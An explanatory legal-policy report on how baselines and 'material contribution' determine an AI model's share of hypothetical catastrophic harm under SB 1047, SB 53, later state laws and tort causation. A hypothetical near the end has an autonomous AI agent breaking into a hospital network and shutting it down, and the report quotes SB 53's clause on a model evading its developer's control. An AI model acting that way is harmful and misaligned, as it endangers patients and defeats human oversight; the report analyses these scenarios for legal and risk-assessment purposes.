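# Counterfactual baselines and "material contribution" when attributing hypothetical harm to an AI model

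## What it means to ask how much a model adds

Before releasing a new AI model, a company commonly checks whether someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. A standard worry is that someone will use the model's help to make a biological or chemical weapon. Much of that help is already available from search engines, textbooks, and AI models that other companies have released. To judge what the new model adds, the company needs a *counterfactual baseline*, a description of how things would be without that model. The choice of baseline also matters legally, because SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, covers catastrophes to which a model would "materially contribute" but does not define that phrase.

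An invented case with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. A small group with some scientific training tries to make and release a dangerous pathogen. With only search engines and textbooks, its chance of success is 2%. Adding model A, which is already on the market, raises the chance to 6%. If the group uses the new model B instead of A, the chance is 6.5%, and if it uses both models, the chance is 7%.

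B's developer can correctly give two figures for how much B adds, depending on the baseline. Compared with search engines and textbooks alone, B raises the group's chance from 2% to 6.5%, or by 4.5 percentage points. But A is already on sale, and withholding B would not take A off the market. With A available, B raises the chance from 6% to 7%, or by 1 point.

| Comparison for model B | Chance without B | Chance with B | Difference | Ratio |
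|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks alone | 2% | 6.5% | 4.5 points | 3.25 |
| A world that already has model A | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 1.17 |

Model A remains available after B is released, so the group can use both. B therefore adds one percentage point, the difference between the 7% figure for both models and the 6% figure for A alone. Subtracting A's 6% from B's 6.5% would be right if B replaced A. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which suits a railway that retires its old equipment when the new equipment arrives. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think a second risky model would probably give an attacker some additional benefit, because two models may have complementary strengths. For example, one might be better at planning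 the work and the other at working out why a laboratory step failed. The invented figure for both models is therefore higher than the 6.5% for B alone.

### Risk, marginal risk and uplift

The percentages above are chances of success, which is not quite the same thing as risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. In the simplest version:

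*risk = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose there is one attempt and that a success would kill 1,000 people (two more invented numbers). *Absolute risk* is the total expected harm when the model is available. With both models on the market it comes to 0.07 × 1,000, or 70 expected deaths. With A alone it is 60, and with only search engines and textbooks it is 20. *Marginal risk* is the difference that the model makes:

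*marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline*

The *baseline* is the situation without the model being assessed. B's marginal risk is 70 − 60 = 10 expected deaths in a world that has A, and 65 − 20 = 45 in a world that has only search engines and textbooks.

When there are several models, the harm the formula attributes to each depends on the order of release. If model A is released first, it adds 40 expected deaths and model B then adds 10. If B is released first, it adds 45 and A then adds 5. The total is 50 either way, but the developer that goes second gets the smaller share, even if its model is the more helpful one. The shares also don't add up to 50 if each developer assesses its model separately. If both use search engines and textbooks as the baseline, they report 40 and 45, which add up to 85. If each includes the other's model in the baseline, they report 5 and 10,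 and neither counts the remaining 35 expected deaths.

Williams and colleagues give a practical reason for using marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to estimate absolute risk, but a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. The invented case partly supports this. Nobody knows how many groups will try or how many people a success would kill, but those unknowns multiply the risk equally with and without B, so B raises the risk in a world with A by a sixth whether there is one attempt or fifty.

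This holds only if releasing B doesn't change the number of attempts. A model that makes a weapon look easier to build might lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. If B's release led to two attempts instead of one, expected deaths would rise from 60 to 140, even though each group's chance of success had risen by only one percentage point.

*Uplift*, the narrower quantity, is how much using the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In the invented case it is 4.5 points or 1 point, depending on the baseline, before multiplying by attempts or deaths. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and partly because researchers who study human performance use it for any gain from AI, harmful or not. This caution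 is reasonable, because a model that gave confident but wrong laboratory advice could leave the group worse off than a textbook would, making its uplift negative.

Researchers measure uplift by giving some people a model and comparing their results with those of people who lack it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a comparison group with internet access but no AI. A study with that comparison group would produce the 4.5-point figure for model B. Producing the 1-point figure would require giving the comparison group model A as well.

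### Why the question comes before any harm

Lawyers usually argue about causes after someone has been injured, when there is a record of what happened and who did what. A company deciding whether to release a model has no injury or record to examine, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet and it has not helped anyone carry out an attack.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

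Companies began writing their own rules before the law required it. These *safety frameworks* set out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members write such frameworks, says they set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards. Such a pause is useful only if the company can predict, from tests on an unreleased model, what the model would contribute to an attack.

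Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which fed into SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma", an idea it takes from an earlier international report. Measures that a government adopts on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may find that it can no longer prevent the harm. Waiting is especially risky with *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer cannot revoke the copies people already have. If B were such a model, its developer would have to get the answer right before releasing it.

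Three terms from the law of causation recur in this debate. A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. A *substantial factor*, under an American test of that name, is conduct that played more than a remote or trivial part in the harm. A *material contribution* is a more than negligible contribution to the harm. Courts accept it in some tort cases (civil claims over injury or damage) where nobody can show but-for cause.

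All three terms fit a past event more easily than a future one. In a hypothetical 1,000 attempts by groups that have both models, about 70 succeed. About 60 would have succeeded with A alone, so B is a but-for cause of roughly 10 successes, assuming that B never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked. After a particular attack, an investigator could at least look for signs of whether it was one of the 10. Before release, there is no particular attack to examine, only the proportion. In some of the other 60, the attackers may have got a vital step from B that A would have supplied had they asked. B was not a but-for cause of those attacks, but it would be odd to call its part in them trivial.

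### Comparison, amount and decision

"Does B make much of a difference?" sounds like a single question, and people often argue about it as if it were. It contains at least three:

- What should the model be up against in the comparison?
- How much difference is enough to count?
- Who decides?

People who agree that marginal risk is what matters can still disagree about how much B adds, because they compare it with different baselines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which it explains as risk beyond what society is used to from prior technologies, such as search engines. On that reading, B adds 4.5 points. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. That wording most naturally includes A, in which case B adds 1 point.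 *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are also inconsistent in specifying whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

The 4.5-point figure describes B in a world without A, which no longer exists once A is on sale. The figure is still legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo, and a researcher can recreate the missing world on a small scale by keeping A from the participants in a study. But with this baseline, the figure measures how much help B can give, not how much harm B's developer could prevent by not releasing it.

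Even if everyone agrees to compare against the world that already has A, they may disagree about whether an increase of 1 percentage point is a lot. In the invented case, it means one extra success in a hundred attempts, or 10 expected deaths for each attempt. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers at least look for "substantial" increases in marginal risk, and defines substantial as greater than detectable. The bar therefore depends on the quality of the measurement. A study with fifty participants would very probably miss a 1-point difference that a study with many thousands could find. Meta's framework of February 2025 set a far higher bar, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, that standard could almost never be met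 by B, because the group has some chance of success even with a library card. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.

Older industries often avoid this argument by setting a limit on absolute risk, which requires no baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards once a model can do certain things. These thresholds leave out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who is likely to attempt an attack.

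Whether a model's contribution meets a threshold also depends on the baseline. If a rule set the threshold at 2 percentage points, B would easily exceed it when compared with search engines and textbooks, but fall short when compared with a world that has A. A threshold that sounds strict can therefore be lenient in practice, and readers can't tell how strict a rule is from the number alone.

Under SB 53, a large developer that hopes to sell B is the first to decide what to compare it with and how much added risk is too much. The developer defines its own thresholds, assesses its own models against them and publishes a summary of the results. But it must describe how it uses outside assessors, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the act excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

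B's developer may not have the facts it needs for the choice. To claim that B adds only 1 percentage point, it has to know that A alone takes the group to 6%, and A belongs to a competitor. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may keep information about their safeguards confidential, and that watching a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them. If A refuses most requests of this kind, the figure with A alone is below 6%, and B may add a good deal more than its developer thinks. They add that competitive pressure could make such misjudgements worse, since a company that overestimates the risk from a rival's model has a reason to spend less on safeguards for its own.

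## How SB 1047, SB 53 and later state laws word the test

California's legislature revised its test for an AI model's part in a catastrophe several times before one version became law. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then SB 53, which became law a year later. New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's definition almost unchanged. Some of the revisions changed only one noun, but they affect whether the developer of model B, in the invented case above, may treat model A as part of the world without B.

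### The difficulty test of April 2024

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 16 April, applied to *covered models*, which were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or with enough computing that they could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26-operation model of 2024. A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The list included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

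This wording includes a baseline. Because the phrase is "a covered model" and not "the covered model", the comparison is most naturally with a world that has no covered models. Suppose A and B are both covered. B's 6.5% is then compared with the group's 2% chance of success without either model, so A's presence on the market doesn't help B's developer. If A is too small to be covered, it stays in the baseline. The group then has a 6% chance before B arrives, and it would be hard to argue that one more percentage point makes the attack significantly easier.

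The draft set no numerical threshold for "significantly" and no unit for difficulty. Difficulty might mean the chance of failing, or the money, time or skill that an attack takes. If a model cut a group's work from four years to one without changing the group's eventual chance of success, whether the model met the test would depend on which measure was used.

Developers also had to count hazardous capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) or modified it in some other way to bring those capabilities out. The listed modifications included combining the model with other software.

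Some covered models could escape most of these duties through a "limited duty exemption". It was open to a developer who could reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety. One way to qualify was by comparison with another model. The new model had to perform worse on the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than either of these:

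- a model below the bill's thresholds that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
- a model that already had an exemption

This resembles an argument from marginal risk, in which a developer points out that an equally good model is already available, but it was much narrower. The older model had to be harmless, or at least have an exemption on that basis, so B's developer could not have relied on A if A was dangerous. Each new model also had to be no more capable than the one it relied on, so a series of exemptions could not gradually admit more capable models. The test was weak because it measured capability with benchmarks commonly used for general performance, and a model could score lower than the older one on all of them and still be better at virology.

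### What the vetoed bill left out

By August 2024 the difficulty test had gone, and so had the exemption. In its place the California Legislature's final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the term "critical harm", which meant a listed harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or by a derivative of one, such as a fine-tuned copy. Those words contain no comparison. A locksmith who teaches a burglar to open a safe has enabled the burglary, whether or not another locksmith down the road would have done the same. The comparison came in through the exclusions, of which there were three:

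- **Public information.** Harm from information in the model's output did not count if the information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.
- **Other software.** Harm from a covered model combined with other software, including other models, did not count if the covered model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to do the harm.
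- **The developer's conduct.** Harm did not count if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled it.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, says the public-information exclusion limits the bill to marginal risks, and gives "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable" as an example of what it removes. The guide also predicts that judges applying the exclusion for the developer's conduct would often look for a but-for cause by asking whether the attacker could have done the harm anyway. Judges might have done so, but that exclusion used the word "enabled" as well as "caused", and a judge could have found that a release enabled an attack that would have happened regardless.

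The phrase "ordinary person" would also have caused trouble, because access could mean obtaining a document or obtaining information one can use. For example, a laboratory method may appear in a journal article that anyone can download but few people can follow. If obtaining the document is enough, the exclusion covers most published science. If the information must be usable, a model that only translates the jargon may be supplying something an ordinary person could not otherwise obtain. Smaller AI models complicate this further, because the bill did not bar them from counting as sources, and one that can explain the article makes it accessible.

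The final text allowed more models into the baseline than the April draft had. Under the April draft, a model that performed as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024 could be covered, and so excluded from the baseline, even if it was trained with less computing. Under the final text of August, a newly trained model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. (Lower figures applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.) A model that cost $60 million to train could therefore be part of the baseline, however good it was, and as training became cheaper, the baseline would have included better models. From 2027, a state agency could also have reset the computing threshold. Raising it would apparently have moved some models out of coverage and into the baseline, even though the wording of the exclusion stayed the same.

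In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. His warning also applies to the exclusion, though he was not writing about it. If a small model gave dangerous information to anyone who asked, the developer of a large model could have cited the small model as a public source and claimed the exclusion for the same information.

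The breadth of the exclusion mattered greatly because SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

### How "materially contribute" entered SB 53

SB 53 used the phrase "materially contribute" before it excluded public information. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing, described a definition in which a developer's work "will materially contribute" to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The damage had to involve a "dangerous capability", such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. The summary listed no exception for public information.

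The legislature amended the bill heavily in early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the amendments as changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exception for public information. But they also lowered the threshold for deaths and injuries to 50.

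The enacted definition of catastrophic risk concerns the chance that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, "will materially contribute" to harm on that scale. The risk must be both foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
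- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition uses "material" twice. The risk must be material, which concerns how likely or serious the event is, and so must the contribution, which concerns how large a part the developer's work would play in the event. In the invented case, B's developer might accept that an attack is quite likely and still argue that B's part in it would be small. SB 53 gives no figure for either use of the word.

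SB 53 also changed the subject of the verb from the model, which "caused or enabled" harm under SB 1047, to the developer's activity, which "contributes" to it. SB 1047 dealt with the developer's conduct in an exclusion. The change helps a developer that wants to focus on its release decision. B's answers might play a large part in a given attack, while the decision to deploy B adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, because the attackers would otherwise have asked A.

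| | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal wording | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or derivative | Developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm |
| Sources that count as the baseline | Everything except covered models; smaller AI models count | For information, everything except covered models and their derivatives; smaller AI models count | For information, everything except foundation models; for "materially contribute", not stated |
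| Degree of similarity or access | None; the measure is difficulty | An ordinary person can reasonably get the information | Public access to the information in a "substantially similar form" |
| Combination with other software | Counts against the model if experts can bring out the capability that way | No critical harm if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability | No catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to the harm |

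SB 53's slight rewording of the rule on other software can change the result. Suppose a chatbot teaches a novice to run an existing protein-design program, without changing what the program can do. Under SB 1047, the chatbot's developer could have argued that the chatbot added nothing to the software's ability, though a court might have replied that software has no ability to help someone who can't operate it. Under SB 53, the question is what the chatbot contributed to the harm, and teaching the novice is an obvious candidate.

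SB 53's version is also close to circular. The definition already requires a material contribution, so an exception for cases without one removes very little. It may still be useful where a developer's model is one component among many, as a reminder that the model's presence in the system does not by itself count as a material contribution. SB 53 omits SB 1047's words "including other models", but this probably changes nothing, because models are ordinarily understood to be software.

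### Which AI models count as outside sources

SB 53's exclusion for information applies when the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". SB 1047 had "covered model" in place of "foundation model", and the new term changes the baseline considerably. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, with no minimum size or cost. A small chatbot that runs on a laptop is therefore a foundation model, as are B and any general-purpose model from several years ago.

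Suppose that models A and B give the same dangerous instructions, nearly word for word, and that no website or book contains them. Under the final text of SB 1047, B's developer would have needed to know how A was trained to tell whether the exclusion applied. If A cost $60 million to train, it would have counted as an outside source, and the exclusion would have applied if the instructions were reasonably accessible through A. If A was a covered model, it would not have counted as an outside source. Under SB 53, A cannot count as the public source, whatever its size.

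Textbooks, journal articles, videos and forum posts can still count as outside sources, and perhaps narrow AI tools can too. A program trained only on protein sequences that can only propose new ones does not obviously meet any part of the three-part definition of a foundation model, so information available from it might count as public. The pages that a search engine finds are outside sources, but a summary that a language model writes at the top of the results is the output of a foundation model.

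The committee's September analysis justifies drawing the line here by quoting the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to focus on marginal risk. It presents the definition of catastrophic risk as a way to follow that advice. In its example, a search engine might point a person to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can "synthesize that information" and guide the person in making a new one. This compares the model with a pre-AI baseline. The analysis is good evidence of what the committee's staff understood the definition to be for, and courts sometimes consult such documents when a statute is ambiguous. But only one committee's staff wrote it, and it does not address the case of a second model arriving after a first.

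### How other models can return to the comparison

A risk that the exclusion doesn't remove from the definition must still satisfy the main clause, so B's developer still has to decide whether deploying B will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Because that clause specifies no baseline, the developer may argue here, as it could not under the exclusion, that A already provides the same help and that B adds one percentage point.

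There is a fair case for allowing the argument. Exclusions commonly settle the easy cases and leave the rest to the general rule. The general rule here concerns what a deployment will contribute to deaths and injuries, which is hard to estimate without considering what attackers would do without it. Nothing in the main clause limits the comparison to books and search engines.

However, this argument could make the words "other than a foundation model" pointless. The legislature stopped developers from excusing B's information by pointing to A. If they can point to A one step later with the same result, it is hard to see what the restriction achieved, and courts are generally reluctant to read a statute so that some of its words have no effect. The committee's search-engine comparison also favours a pre-AI baseline for the whole definition, since the analysis applies marginal risk to "catastrophic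 risk" as a whole, not just to the exclusion.

The two positions are closer than they look. Under the exclusion, one public source settles the question, and the developer need not show that attackers would find it or that it would serve them as well as the model does. If A comes in only under the main clause, its existence alone does not settle the question. B's developer would have to show that A makes B's contribution immaterial in practice, which requires evidence about who can access A, what A refuses to answer and whether the two models together are more useful than either alone. The restriction therefore still has an effect on this reading, because another model can count as evidence but does not automatically excuse the developer. This seems the better reading of the text, although B's developer could still reach a 1-point figure if the evidence supports one.

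### Three test cases

If a user asks a model for the incubation period of a disease and it gives the figure found in any medical textbook, the answer does not meet any of the three versions of the test. An attack would not be significantly harder without a model that recites the figure, an ordinary person can find it in a library, and the textbook prints it in much the same form. Under SB 53, the answer probably also fails an earlier requirement, because reciting a textbook is hardly "expert-level assistance".

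The difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 starts to matter when a model restates a fact from a specialist paper in plain English. SB 1047's exclusion depended on whether an ordinary person had reasonable access to the information. SB 53's exclusion doesn't mention an ordinary person and depends on whether the information is public in a substantially similar form. A developer can argue that the paper's form is similar enough because it states the same fact. If the person asking couldn't use the technical version, others can argue the opposite, because the model changed the form.

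A novice wants to produce a pathogen. Every step has been published, but the steps are scattered across dozens of sources, some of them wrong or out of date. The model selects the correct steps, puts them in order, adapts them to the novice's equipment and explains why failed attempts went wrong.

Under the April 2024 draft, this would very likely be a hazardous capability, because the novice would have a much harder time without such help. The final text of SB 1047 is less clear, because it does not specify whether "the information" means the individual facts or the working plan they add up to. The facts were all accessible, so the exclusion applied on the first reading, but the plan was not.

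SB 53 also does not specify whether to compare the whole output or each part with public sources, but "in a substantially similar form" suggests the whole. A corrected plan for this novice's equipment exists nowhere on the web, and a collection of papers containing its ingredients is not very similar to it. The diagnosis of the failed attempt is even less like anything public, because it depends on what this person did wrong. The committee's example of a model that synthesises what a search engine only finds is nearly the same case. A developer could still try to divide the output, conceding that the diagnosis is new but claiming the exclusion for the recipe. The text does not forbid this, and only part of the help would then count.

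Dividing the output creates a difficulty for anyone who measures uplift. If a comparison group has internet access, its results reflect only the public information its members find, which won't be all of it. Some of the measured advantage of the group with the model may therefore come from public facts that the model supplied promptly and the comparison group missed. An attacker would have that advantage too, but SB 53's exclusion arguably removes the part of the risk that comes from it.

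Suppose someone gives an AI agent a target and then leaves the agent to work alone. The agent finds a way into a hospital network's computers and shuts them down, using only techniques described in public security reports.

The exclusion for information does not fit this case, even if similar break-ins have been described publicly, because the harm comes from what the agent did and not from anything it told anyone. The developer can still argue that the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm, or invoke the exception for other software. That exception may come up if the agent used hacking programs that other people wrote, but an agent that chose, aimed and ran them would seem to have contributed a great deal. To argue otherwise, the developer would have to show that a person or a simple script could have done the same with the same tools, and the statute does not state whether that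 comparison is relevant.

If a human hacker supervises the agent and approves each step, the model has meaningful human oversight, so SB 53's cyberattack clause no longer applies. The July version of the bill had covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted version has no equivalent of "assist". Helping a person is therefore enough for weapons, but for cyberattacks the model has to act largely on its own. Under SB 1047, the instructions alone could have been enough, because its list of harms included damage from a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

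### Public web pages that an AI wrote

SB 53 and the final version of SB 1047 both have an exclusion for information that is available from other sources, but certain AI models don't count as other sources. Neither bill has a rule for web pages that contain text from an AI model.

Suppose someone gets foundation model A to produce a dangerous protocol and posts it on a public forum, and foundation model B later outputs a similar protocol. On a literal reading of SB 53, the information is excluded because the forum is a public source other than a foundation model. On another reading, "source" means origin, so the source is A and the exclusion would not apply.

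The literal reading is far easier to apply. A developer can check whether a page exists, but often can't tell who or what wrote it, and many pages mix human and machine writing. The drawback is that the literal reading lets foundation models' output into the baseline as soon as somebody publishes it, even though the legislature excluded the models themselves. A developer could even benefit from its own earlier model's failures, if users had posted enough of them. Reading "source" as origin avoids this problem and fits the committee's interest in what earlier technologies made possible, but it requires knowing where a particular page's content came from, which may be impossible. A workable compromise might be to ask whether the information was public before capable general-purpose models existed, but the statute contains no such date.

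The exclusion applies if the information "is" otherwise accessible, with no indication of when. A developer assessing B before release would naturally check what is accessible at that time. Six months later, the forum post may have appeared, or a journal may have withdrawn the paper the developer relied on. An initially correct assessment can therefore become wrong in either direction without any change to B.

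### What the definition triggers, and who applies it first

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not block a release when a catastrophic risk is found. It imposes duties to plan, disclose and report. A large developer must set its own thresholds, describe in its framework how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, and publish summaries with each new model. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

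The definition also affects what developers must report after an incident. They must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, and these include harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. After an attack, B's developer would have to decide quickly whether B had materially contributed to it. If it concluded that the attackers had used only information available in textbooks, no catastrophic risk would have materialised in the legal sense, and no report would be due under that heading.

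So the developer is the first to interpret "materially contribute", both before release and after an incident. Its own framework can limit that interpretation, because California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its framework. The statute doesn't name a baseline. But if B's developer writes in its framework that it will compare B only with search engines and textbooks, it can't switch to a comparison with A when the results look bad without publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. A framework that doesn't specify a baseline constrains the developer much less.

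SB 53 also protects staff responsible for safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who thought that A should be left out of the comparison might be protected even if the employer had included it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to these whistleblower protections, arguing that the terms were subjective and open to different interpretations. The same looseness affects every duty that depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

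Few official sources explain what "materially contribute" means. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but those would not define a material contribution. Summaries by interested parties tend to repeat the phrase or blur it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its letter of support for SB 53 of risks that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to a mass casualty incident. The statute uses "will" instead of "could", and applies "foreseeable" to the risk rather than the contribution. Of the documents from the legislative process, the committee's September analysis comes closest to an explanation, but it explains the purpose of the definition more than the meaning of "contribute".

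Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" and "foundation model" are not on the list. The review therefore covers who must make assessments but not what they must assess. The legislature can amend the other definitions at any time, but the act does not require anyone to advise it each year on whether the exclusion still makes sense.

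Most outside criticism of the definitions has also been about who is covered. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, objects that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities that regulators would update regularly. Such a change could have altered the baseline under SB 1047, because the exclusion used the same term as the rest of the bill. It would not under SB 53, because "foundation model" does not depend on the threshold. If 200 models come within these laws, the developer of each will have to decide how to treat the other 199 in its baseline.

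### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The Assembly's amending bill, published as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's causal clause and all of its exclusions, including the phrase "a source other than a foundation model". It replaces the act's earlier definitions, including a clause on harm done through other people's actions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the Senate bill that amended the act and confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

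Two features of New York's law could affect the argument about other models. The Assembly text preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk. "Factor" is broad enough for B's developer to point to A. But the provision doesn't specify how a court should treat that assertion, and being able to blame A doesn't show that B's contribution was immaterial. Morrison Foerster also reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules implementing the act. The office is a more promising source of guidance on the shared wording than California's yearly review, if it chooses to use its power that way.

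Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which repeats SB 53's exclusions word for word (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the whole definition as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

Lawyers' summaries of the Illinois law can get details wrong. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering information already public in a substantially similar form, but omits the part about foundation models. A developer who relied on that summary might conclude that A counted as a public source. The firm also describes the risk as one that a model will materially contribute to deaths or injuries "or result in" $1 billion of damage, which implies a separate causal test for property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine applies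 "materially contribute" to both. The California and New York texts support that reading, since "materially contribute to" is their only verb for either kind of harm.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether they have substantially complied with its act. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and must report material deviations. The audit could expose a developer that promised one baseline and used another. It would help less if the developer openly chose a generous baseline and stuck to it, because the act doesn't set a baseline for "materially contribute" either.

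A federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the draft has its own definition of catastrophic risk. It also lists a defined term with no counterpart in SB 53, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which suggests that the sponsors mean to address how much risk may remain as well as what causes it.

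The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk "largely aligns" with those in the state laws. That is enough detail for most purposes, but not for identifying the baseline. SB 1047 and SB 53 are also similar, yet SB 1047 uses "covered model" where SB 53 uses "foundation model", and that difference determines whether a smaller AI model can count as a public source.

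## Cause in tort law: but-for, substantial factor and material contribution

Courts were deciding who had contributed to an injury long before SB 53 used the phrase "materially contribute", using rules that come mostly from tort law. Suppose a group carries out an attack with help from model B, and a victim sues B's developer. The developer answers that the group could have carried out the attack with model A instead. Leaving aside whether the attackers' own crime relieves the developer of responsibility, this defense succeeds under some of tort law's tests for cause and fails under others.

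### The but-for test and the two fires

Judges normally begin with the but-for test, under which a claim usually fails if the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Robertson (2009) describes this test as dominant, and section 26 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adopts it. The Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow them but don't have to.

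The but-for test sets the baseline by removing only the defendant's wrongful conduct from the world as it was, so A stays on the market. In the invented case, 70 of 1,000 attempts succeed when the groups have both models, and 60 would succeed with A alone. Without more evidence about a particular successful attack, the chance that it depended on B is 10 in 70, or about 14%. A claimant ordinarily has to show that causation is more likely than not, which some courts take to mean that the defendant must have at least doubled the risk. These figures meet neither standard, so B's developer would win.

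If A had never existed, 65 attempts would have succeeded with B and 20 without it. The chance that a successful attack depended on B would then be 45 in 65, or about 69%, and the claimant would have a good case. A's release has therefore improved the legal position of B's developer, although B gives the same help.

The but-for test fails in a well-known type of case. Two careless campers start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have burned it just as quickly. The house would have burned without either camper's fire, so under the test neither camper's negligence is a cause. The owner recovers nothing, but could have recovered if only one camper had been careless. Open Casebook's *XIV. Causation*, a chapter of teaching materials, notes that the law tends not to allow this result, since additional negligence should not free everyone from liability.

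### Rules for more than one sufficient cause

Under section 27 of the Restatement, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) connects this rule with *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case in which a railway's fire had merged with another fire. Sebok (2024) also reads section 27 as agreeing with *Anderson*, and discusses both two wrongful causes and a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one. If a camper's fire would have caused the harm alone, it is still a factual cause even when lightning started the other fire.

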